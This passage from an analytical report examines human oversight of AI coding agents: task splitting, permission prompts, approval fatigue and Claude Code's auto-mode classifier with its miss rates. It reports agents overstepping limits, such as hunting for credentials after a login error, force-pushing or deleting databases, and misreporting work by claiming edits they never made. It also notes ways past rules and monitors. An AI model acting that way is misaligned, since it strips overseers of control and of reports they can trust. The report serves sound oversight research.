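| Average prompts per issue | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Requests for code that included the developer's own expertise | 47% | 64% |

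Splitting took more prompts per issue attempted but fewer per issue resolved, about 13 compared with 18 without splitting (prompts divided by success rate). Prompts are only a rough measure of human time, though, because a developer who splits an issue also has to work out how to divide it.

When a one-shot attempt failed, the developer had to understand a large set of changes she had not planned, sometimes including changes to the tests, before she could tell the agent what was wrong. Developers who split their work into parts could catch a mistake before the agent built on it.

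### Harder issues or stronger developers

The developers chose their own strategies, so the gap between 38% and 83% may partly reflect which issues they split and which developers split them. One participant trusted the agent with self-contained issues but gave it more direction on those involving several parts of the code. If others did the same, the split issues were harder, and the real advantage of splitting is larger than this gap.

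The bias could also run the other way. A developer has to understand an issue fairly well to divide it, and if she has no idea where a fault lies, she may have little choice but to paste in the whole report. Developers in the study resolved all five bugs that only affected the user interface, but only 5 of the 13 other bugs, which were the hardest kind of issue. If developers mostly handed over whole the bugs they understood least, the comparison makes splitting look better than it is.

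Stronger developers could explain some of the gap too. Those who had been most active in a project supplied their own expertise in 70% of their requests for code, compared with 48% for the others. Developers resolved 14 of 22 issues when they supplied such expertise and 2 of 7 when they didn't. They also resolved more when they wrote some of the code themselves (11 of 14, against 5 of 15). The developers who split their work read the existing code themselves more often, so the effect of splitting is hard to separate from the effect of knowing the project and taking part in the work. Experience with Cursor explains little, since only three participants had any. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) similarly found that experienced Claude users attempted higher-value tasks and succeeded more often.

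The sample is also very small. Kumar and colleagues don't give the counts behind the two success rates, but there were only 16 successes altogether, so if each issue belongs to only one group, the 83% must be 5 of 6 or 10 of 12. One different outcome would change that rate by at least eight percentage points. The researchers ran no significance tests and warn against generalising. Most participants were new to agents, and their employer was promoting AI tools.

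The agent was also much weaker than current ones. Even its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of only about an hour, so an issue that takes most of an hour was near the agent's limit. Splitting can help a lot with such tasks. Judging by METR's latest horizons, recent models would probably resolve most of these issues without splitting them. Kumar and colleagues expect their findings to last because people change more slowly than models do. That is plausible for the difficulty of understanding a large failed change, but developers may now face it on jobs that take days.

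### When the AI does the splitting

The developers divided the work themselves in Kumar and colleagues' study, whereas in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), the AI divided it and the user could correct each part. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python each used three tools, all built on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

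The first tool worked like ChatGPT, attempting the whole analysis and then taking follow-up requests. The step-by-step tool proposed one subgoal at a time, such as cleaning a column of ratings, and listed its assumptions for the user to edit. It then wrote and ran the code for that subgoal before proposing the next. The phase-by-phase tool listed all its assumptions about the data, then wrote a plan for the whole analysis, then wrote all the code. The user could edit the result of each phase before the next began.

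The researchers set traps in the data. One task asked for the top five highly rated Nivea products in a grocery dataset, and the AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and failed to clean up the ratings. Without human help, all three tools failed every task ten times out of ten. The experiment therefore measured how well people noticed and corrected the AI's mistakes.

By that measure, the researchers found no significant difference between the tools. Participants completed 101 of 108 tasks, with hints when they needed them. They failed one task with the chat tool, two with the phase-by-phase tool and four with the step-by-step tool, too few to compare. They declared a task finished while an error remained 13 times with the chat tool, 10 times with the phase-by-phase tool and 8 times with the step-by-step tool. This trend favours small steps but could easily be chance. The time people took didn't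 differ significantly either.

Participants felt significantly more in control with both of the tools that split the work, and they found it easier to check the AI's output and to step in when it went wrong. One participant was not afraid to edit a step because it was only a couple of lines long. Another said they tended to accept the chat tool's assumptions without question when it presented them as fixed.

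Splitting also had drawbacks for the user. The phase-by-phase tool left people significantly more overwhelmed with information than the chat tool did. Some users of the step-by-step tool disliked not knowing what would come next, and several people preferred the chat tool because it took less thought or produced a result sooner. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a tool could first attempt the whole task and then let the user correct the result at many points. Many Codex users already seem to work roughly this way.

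A sense of control can also mislead. One participant felt less need to check the final result after inspecting each step, which is reasonable only if the steps can't go wrong in combination. Kazemitabaar and colleagues note that they measured perceived control and that later work should measure actual control.

It is also unclear how much of the feeling came from splitting. Both tools that split the work also let people edit the code directly and ask side questions without disturbing the main task, and the chat tool allowed neither. Participants complained in particular about the missing editor, so adding one to the chat tool might have closed some of the gap.

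### One response or a whole conversation

Both of those studies involved about twenty people. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million records from its API, through which other companies' software calls Claude. The data came from one week in November 2025. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed without AI.

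In the API data, success fell slowly as tasks got longer, from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Success holds up on longer tasks in chat. Claude.ai conversations succeeded 67% of the time, against 49% for API records, even though the average chat task was longer (3.1 hours of human work, against 1.7).

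Anthropic's explanation is that a person in a conversation can clarify the request, correct Claude and work towards a solution in stages. That would make chat a form of splitting, in which the user decides after each reply what to ask for next. Chat takes more of the user's time, about 15 minutes per task by Claude's estimate, compared with 5 minutes for the API.

The two samples differ in too many other ways for a comparison to measure the benefit of conversation. Each API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session. If an agent makes an error in one step and fixes it in the next, the first record may count as a failure. A longer chat can instead combine several tasks, so five separate one-hour requests could look like one five-hour task.

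Programming and mathematical tasks also made up more of API use (52%) than of chat (36%). These tasks are harder for Claude than many everyday requests. Within Claude.ai, Claude rated 61% of software development requests as successful, compared with 78% of requests for help with personal life. Some of the chat users' advantage would therefore remain even if they sent only one message each.

Any 50% length estimated from such data is also sensitive to small errors in the measured success rate. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output, shows that how much a small shift in success changes the task length at a given success rate depends heavily on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a typical API task under an hour takes half an hour and a typical one over five hours takes eight. Success then falls by about four percentage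 points each time the length doubles, so if Claude graded its own work four points too generously, the true 50% length would be about half the estimate. Anthropic is confident only that its measures are directionally correct.

The index also shows that the share of Claude.ai conversations in which the user gave Claude a task and let it finish with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. It also used a newer model to classify the November conversations, which may account for a little of the change.

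### The work of watching

Splitting work requires people to check it more often, which many find tiresome. The title of *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) comes from users' complaints. One Reddit user reported watching most of an agent's actions because it strayed from instructions so often, and said this took several times longer than doing the job alone.

Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user had not expected, excluding complaints that a model wasn't capable enough. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. In 15% of the failures, the agent kept running without making progress. In 13% it ignored instructions, in 12% it departed from an agreed plan or expected course, and in 10% it falsely reported what it had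 done, for example by saying it had updated a file when it had not.

These figures are shares of complaints, not failure rates. People post about frustrating or unusual events, and most of the forums were about coding or running models at home. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures those users had encountered most often were not the ones most common on Reddit. The survey was also limited, since each participant rated only five categories and each category had at most 17 raters.

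The survey's most worrying result is that participants expected the most serious kinds of failure, such as agents bypassing security controls or taking consequential actions without asking, to be the hardest to notice. Excessive flattery, which 13 of 16 raters had experienced, is easy to see in the replies. If these perceptions are right, a person who reviews each small piece of work will mostly catch minor failures unless they also check what the agent did along the way. However, participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it, so some of the fear may come from unfamiliarity.

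Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of complaints over the 18 months, while wasted time and resources, and agents stopping too early, made up a growing share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people now delegate larger tasks, which give an agent more room to waste effort. The trend is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because a drop in one kind of complaint raises the share of all the others.

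After a failure, users most often changed their instructions. When an agent had overstepped, they tended to restrict its permissions, and when it had misreported its work, they checked more by hand. One participant now limits how long the agent may run and forbids it to write code until they have agreed on the scope, which in effect splits one handover into two. Another threw away the agent's changes, redid the fix alone, and now reads every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. Both rated the failure as minor and would delegate again.

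*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Before giving agents more autonomy, the developers wanted them to be reliable and wanted to be able to limit, observe and reverse their actions.

People may also supervise an AI less closely as they get used to it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study of 56 engineering students who saw an AI's answers to seven questions about videos. After each answer, the students said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it and check the result, or delegate fully. They chose to use it and check in 59% of cases, but the odds of a more hands-off choice rose by about 22% with each question,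 even after the researchers adjusted for how much the students trusted the system. The students were only stating intentions, and the increase could reflect fatigue rather than growing familiarity.

### An experiment on task size

None of these studies randomly assigned people to hand over small or large pieces of work. Kazemitabaar and colleagues came closest, since every participant used every tool in a balanced order. But the AI split the work, the tasks were meant to take at most 15 minutes, and the tools differed in more than how they divided the work.

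A better test would take real jobs, each worth a day or more of human work, and randomly decide whether the developer hands each one over whole or in parts. A third group could receive parts that someone else had defined, to separate the effect of dividing a job from that of knowing the project. The researchers would record each developer's total time, including planning the split and reading the results, and would look for defects both at the end of the session and weeks later. They would also have to repeat the test with newer models, because a job worth splitting for one agent may be one that the next can easily do whole.

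## Permission prompts in coding agents: approving every action

Each time developers start a coding agent, they decide which of its actions must wait for their approval. A permission prompt is the agent's request for approval before it takes a single action, such as changing a file or running a command. If the agent asks before every action, the user checks the work in the smallest possible pieces, however large the job is. Usage data and surveys suggest that many users stop reading the prompts closely.

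### What each mode leaves to the user

New Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. Before auto mode, users chose mainly among four other modes, which are still available according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In Manual mode, the agent can read the project's files but must ask before most edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and uses of the network. In accept-edits mode, it can also change, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. In plan mode, it studies the program and writes a plan, but it may not edit the program until the user accepts the plan.

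Bypass mode approves every action automatically. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer. Users can also write allow-rules, which approve particular commands in advance, and deny-rules, which block commands even in bypass mode. Anthropic's developer guide, *SDK Permissions*, suggested starting a task with prompts and switching to accept-edits later for faster work.

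OpenAI built Codex around a sandbox, a boundary that the computer's operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates what the agent can reach (the sandbox) from when it must ask for approval (the approval policy). Under the usual preset, Auto, Codex works freely inside the project folder with the network off, and asks for approval to go beyond those limits. If the folder has no version control, which lets people restore earlier versions of files, Codex recommends read-only access instead.

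GitHub's coding agent has a different kind of limit, in that it can push its changes to a separate branch of the code but not directly to the main one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the stricter limits set by some developers interviewed for the paper, who don't let an agent carry out such operations at all.

| Tool and mode | What the agent does without asking | What the user still decides |
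|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reads and searches the project | Most edits, commands and network requests, one at a time |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Also changes and deletes project files | Most other commands; whether the finished edits are right |
| Claude Code, plan | Explores and writes a plan | Whether the plan is right, and how closely to supervise the work that follows |
| Claude Code, bypass | Almost everything | Limits set beforehand; whether the result is right |
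| Codex, read-only | Reads files and answers questions | Every edit, command and network request |
| Codex, Auto | Edits and runs commands in the project folder, offline | Anything outside the folder or on the network |
| Codex, full access | Everything, with no sandbox | Limits set beforehand; whether the result is right |
| GitHub's coding agent | Pushes changes to its own branch | Whether the changes enter the main branch |

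Codex's boundary greatly reduces the number of prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, the billing migration's 600 actions would produce about 43 prompts. At ten seconds each, the programmer would spend about seven minutes on them, instead of the hundred minutes needed to approve every action.

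But a folder boundary doesn't reflect how much the files inside it matter. If the old database were a file in the project folder, the agent could delete it without a prompt in either Codex's Auto preset or Claude Code's accept-edits mode. If the database ran on another machine, both tools would normally ask first.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

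Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the growth of auto-approval does not mean people have given up oversight.

The data fit that account but don't establish it. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, in which case the curve might reflect which users stayed more than how each one changed. Manual approval was also the default, so some people may have preferred auto-approval all along and taken a while to change the setting.

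An interruption isn't always a sign of careful monitoring. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had received enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how closely they are monitored.

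Claude also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). In 11% of cases, it stopped to request approval before an action.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent analysis of real coding sessions, is less reassuring about the agent's restraint. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and that share hardly changed with how much of the code the person wrote. Users often corrected the agent, but mostly after it had stopped. They pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. Those sessions still introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. The sessions differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't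 measure the agent's effect, but frequent correction evidently left many vulnerabilities in place.

### Unused capacity or sensible caution

Anthropic concluded from its study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder noted that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have made similar arguments.

Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length in three months, to over 45 minutes. The growth was concentrated in about one turn in a thousand. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was relatively stable, which Anthropic attributes to many inexperienced users arriving. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined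 work.

Anthropic's comparison of these turns with METR's five-hour horizon adds little because the two measure different kinds of time. Users may also be right to stop well short of a length at which the model fails half the time.

The rest of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded. The result suggests that people at Anthropic could safely intervene less as the tool improved, but it doesn't show how much further they could have cut back, which is needed to establish an overhang. Researchers could test for one by randomly assigning comparable tasks to closer or looser supervision, then counting the failures that reached the finished product and any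 damage done during the work.

The median turn length also affects how much control a user gives up with full auto-approve. In a session of 45-second turns, she can review the changes within a minute, though an agent can delete a database in that time. With a 45-minute turn, she waits 45 minutes to review them unless she interrupts.

### How users answer the prompts

By mid-2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

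Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that started a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send data too. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

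Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. That 25% can't be compared directly with February's 20% and 40%, because those figures are for newer and more experienced users separately.

OpenAI saw the same habits in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file contained a permanent approval for a command that launches another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

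Anthropic's 97% approval rate could mean that 97% of the requests were harmless. The automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in place of a person doesn't get tired, yet it approved about 99% of the actions sent to it. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer was inattentive or had little to reject. This caution applies to Anthropic's figure even though the two groups of requests came from different products and may have differed in risk.

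The rise from 93% to 97% might likewise reflect growing inattention, or agents that propose fewer bad actions. Users who dislike prompts may also have turned them off, which would change the group still answering them. More direct evidence comes from a controlled test by Anthropic, in which most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Both companies published these figures while promoting automated reviewers as a replacement for prompts, so they had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research* that the analyses AI labs publish "often answer the lab's questions".

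### Approval fatigue in independent studies

Independent researchers have also found approval fatigue, though mostly by asking people about it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

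People don't treat all prompts alike, however. In the same survey, 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. Most were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment. This is a reasonable way to ration attention if people can recognise dangerous requests.

Users often can't tell from an approval prompt what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of harm to users' files and traces 105 of them partly to the way users reviewed the agent's actions. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information, sometimes because it showed the command and not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Because the reports only cover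 cases that went wrong, they don't measure how much damage the prompts prevented.

Careful habits in code review also don't carry over to approving actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of them often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. The actions included reading passwords and other secrets, running destructive commands, and connecting to outside services. Many effects of such actions never appear in the finished code, so reviewing it won't reveal them.

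The developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than the others. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It may exist because people who approve more freely run into more problems. The survey relied on self-reports, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions in quality checks, many because they were completed implausibly fast.

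In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Some participants wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow, but this blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. They set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decisions until the agent was running. Rules therefore don't remove the need for judgement at the prompt unless people are willing to decide in advance.

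### Plans and single actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for single actions. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. A plan describes the direction of the work in ordinary language, whereas a command is short, technical and often hard to connect with the goal. If people focus on what they can understand and care about, they could oversee an agent better by reviewing larger units of work.

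Developers' accounts of their own supervision are consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, their main reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers were also least likely to give agents high autonomy in planning (34%, compared with 53% for testing). In a small survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

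However, the gap could arise even if people examined plans and actions equally carefully, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose users object to each decision 3% of the time, and reject a plan if they object to anything in it. They would then reject a plan with sixteen independent decisions about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16). Real decisions aren't independent or equally doubtful, but the calculation shows that plan size alone could account for the whole gap.

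Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting an action. At Claude Code's approval prompt, a user who wants one change to a plan can choose to keep planning and tell Claude what to revise, so some of the 39% are probably requests for small changes. Refusing a command interrupts work already under way, and may not make clear whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify which. People who ask for a plan may also have harder tasks or want to supervise more closely. They see far fewer plans than commands, so they have less chance to get tired of them.

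A fair comparison would put the same fault in a plan and in a permission prompt. In the billing migration, one group of programmers could get a plan that deletes the old database before anyone has checked the copy, while another group gets the delete command as a prompt at the same stage. The share of each group that notices the fault would measure scrutiny separately from the number of things to reject. Without such a test, the 39% is evidence that users often want plans changed, but not that they catch the dangerous ones.

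### What an approved plan leaves open

Approving a plan takes far fewer decisions than approving every action, but it can hand the agent a very large piece of work at once. In Claude Code, a user who accepts a plan also chooses how the agent will carry it out. Anthropic lists an option to review each edit by hand, but the first option on the prompt starts auto mode, or accepts edits automatically where auto mode is unavailable. If the user started the session with bypass enabled, the first option turns off further prompts instead. The programmer could therefore spend ten minutes on a plan for the forty-hour migration and make no other decisions until the agent finishes.

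Those ten minutes may be well spent, because she can see whether invoices come before refunds and whether amounts keep two decimals or four. Fixing either in the plan takes much less work than rewriting finished modules. But the agent chooses which decisions the plan mentions. If the plan lists only "convert the amounts", she may not realise there is a rounding decision to make.

A plan also can't include steps the agent improvises after something fails. In one example Anthropic adapted from its log of internal incidents, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings and files for other credentials. The user's original request gave no reason to expect that. A person reviewing individual actions could have refused the search, but might have approved it as another routine command.

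Users can combine the two kinds of review by approving the plan and keeping prompts only for actions that would be hard to undo. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The programmer could let the agent edit the modules freely but write a rule that forces a prompt whenever it runs the command that deletes a database. Such rules match the command as written, so the agent could still delete the database without a prompt by running a script whose name doesn't reveal what it does.

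## Auto mode: a classifier takes over the approvals

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, judges what an action would do and whether the user asked for it, whereas a user's rules match the wording of a command. Anthropic introduced the mode as a research preview in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), explaining that the old approval prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

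### How an action gets through

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, so it still blocks the actions they deny and still prompts the user where they require it. It then lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse with version control. The classifier checks the rest, mainly shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

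Many users had set rules that allowed every Python command. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, because otherwise the classifier would never review the commands that can do the most damage. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a test command, still apply, so Anthropic warns that a destructive option added to an allowed command could run without review.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material with written reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms.

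Both stages receive the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already agreed. It removes the outputs because a file or web page may contain text meant to hijack an AI. In Anthropic's tests, a version that received both the explanations and the outputs was worse at catching overreach.

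The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. It can examine a script that the agent wrote during the session, because writing the script was an action, but if a cleanup script was already in the project, the classifier presumably has to judge it by its name.

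The classifier treats whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Suppose the billing programmer asks only to move to the new database without losing data. If the agent then decides to delete the old database, the classifier blocks it, because the default rules forbid destroying things that existed before the session. If she explicitly tells the agent to delete that database, the classifier can allow it. A few prohibitions, mainly on sending private data outside, apply even if she asks.

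She can also tell the agent not to delete anything until she has checked the copy. The classifier then blocks the deletion until she lifts the ban, even if the agent concludes that the copy is good. But the ban exists only in the conversation, and it may be lost on a long job when Claude Code condenses older messages to make room. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

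When the classifier refuses an action, the agent keeps working. It receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Three wrong refusals in a row would be very rare if they were independent, so a streak suggests that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, or that the classifier doesn't know the user's systems. Anthropic says the second is the usual cause. If the classifier doesn't return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

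### The first error rates

Anthropic published the classifier's first error rates in March. In a sample of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, which are dangerous steps an agent took to get the job done without the user's authorisation.

These two rates trade off against each other. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Even if all 600 of the migration's actions went to the classifier, the full system would wrongly refuse only two or three, compared with about fifty for the first stage alone. Since a wrong refusal usually requires only a retry, Anthropic might have accepted more of them to catch more overreach, but it chose a mode that rarely blocks harmless actions.

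Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also included only actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a program) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

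The miss rate applies to each action, so the chance of at least one miss grows over a long job. If the agent overreached once in each of the migration's ten modules, and the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each attempt, there would be an 84% chance that at least one got through. How often the agent overreaches therefore matters as much as the miss rate, but Anthropic published only the miss rate.

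Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It also said the mode does not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. The case for making it the default therefore depends on how carefully ordinary users review actions.

### A dangerous command for 1,053 testers

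In August, Anthropic published a study of that question. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

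Across the same cases, the testers refused the command in 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The published counts imply the following overlap.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester who reviewed only the commands the classifier let through would have caught six more out of 116, so adding an inattentive person to the classifier helps very little.

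Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If every action in the migration needed approval, the programmer would reach her fiftieth prompt before the agent finished the first of the ten modules. But fatigue explains only a small part of the result, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

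The participants may have approved so much because they had little to lose. The code wasn't theirs, nobody's data was at risk, and they had a paid session to get through. A programmer who knows that a database holds six years of invoices has a reason to read a delete command. Developers say they read delete requests more carefully than other requests, though this is self-reported.

The test also favored the classifier. Its main weakness is judging whether the user has consented, which a real user can do better because she knows what she meant. But the test used a clearly dangerous command in an artificial project, which measures whether each side recognizes danger. The study also counted only missed dangers, not how often each side would have refused something harmless. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the comparison and reported the results.

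Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half of the classifier's share. This gap is good evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers better than people who approve commands out of habit, but weak evidence about careful reviewers or ambiguous requests. An independent team could test both by planting flawed requests in developers' real work, with their consent. Some requests would be plainly destructive, and others would be dangerous only because the user had asked for something slightly different.

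### Flagged sessions and extra pull requests

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that allow the use of their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severity 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live customer database. Unrequested harm at that level or above appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

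These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they depend on what the monitoring flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that each mode had 100,000 sessions and the monitoring flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. The percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic could settle which mode is worse by publishing the number of flagged and total sessions in each.

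Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Auto mode doesn't work with some older models, so the manual sessions may have included more of those, and older models may make more mistakes. People may also keep manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Sessions like his would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. But auto sessions may run longer and so offer more chances for harm, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

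Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. But the people who turned it on early were probably the keenest users of agents and might have submitted more anyway. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the pull requests, or how many the team accepted.

The change of default offered a better comparison, because most individual and team accounts moved to auto mode on a known date in August while Enterprise accounts stayed as they were. Comparing how each group's output and harm changed around that date would remove much of the selection bias, since most users in the first group hadn't chosen the mode themselves.

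In adversarial tests by outside firms, auto mode stopped most attempts to make it approve harmful actions, but not all of them.

### From preview to default

Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026 and announced a month later that it would become the default. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported on 14 August that the change had taken effect. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans then started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Anthropic also stopped charging those customers for the classifier's work. From late October, it extended the default to most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

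Enterprise customers at first had to opt in to auto mode, so that their administrators had time to review the change. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside guide, listed auto mode as the starting mode on three plans when its text was checked against the software on 26 August, and on every plan by 12 November. Anthropic confirms that interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on all plans and through all cloud providers, though administrators can switch it off. Sessions under Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, start with manual prompts, as do runs that a script launches with no person present.

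Anthropic has also extended the default to agents that customers build themselves. Since 4 November, it says, the setup assistant for agents that run on its servers has given their built-in tools the automatic policy unless the developer asks for something else.

The new default matters because many people never change default settings. Before August, new Claude Code users approved actions one at a time until they found a way to avoid it. Now they see no routine prompts unless they choose to. They can set rules that always require a prompt for particular actions, and some companies do. Vorwerck gives the example of an engineering manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

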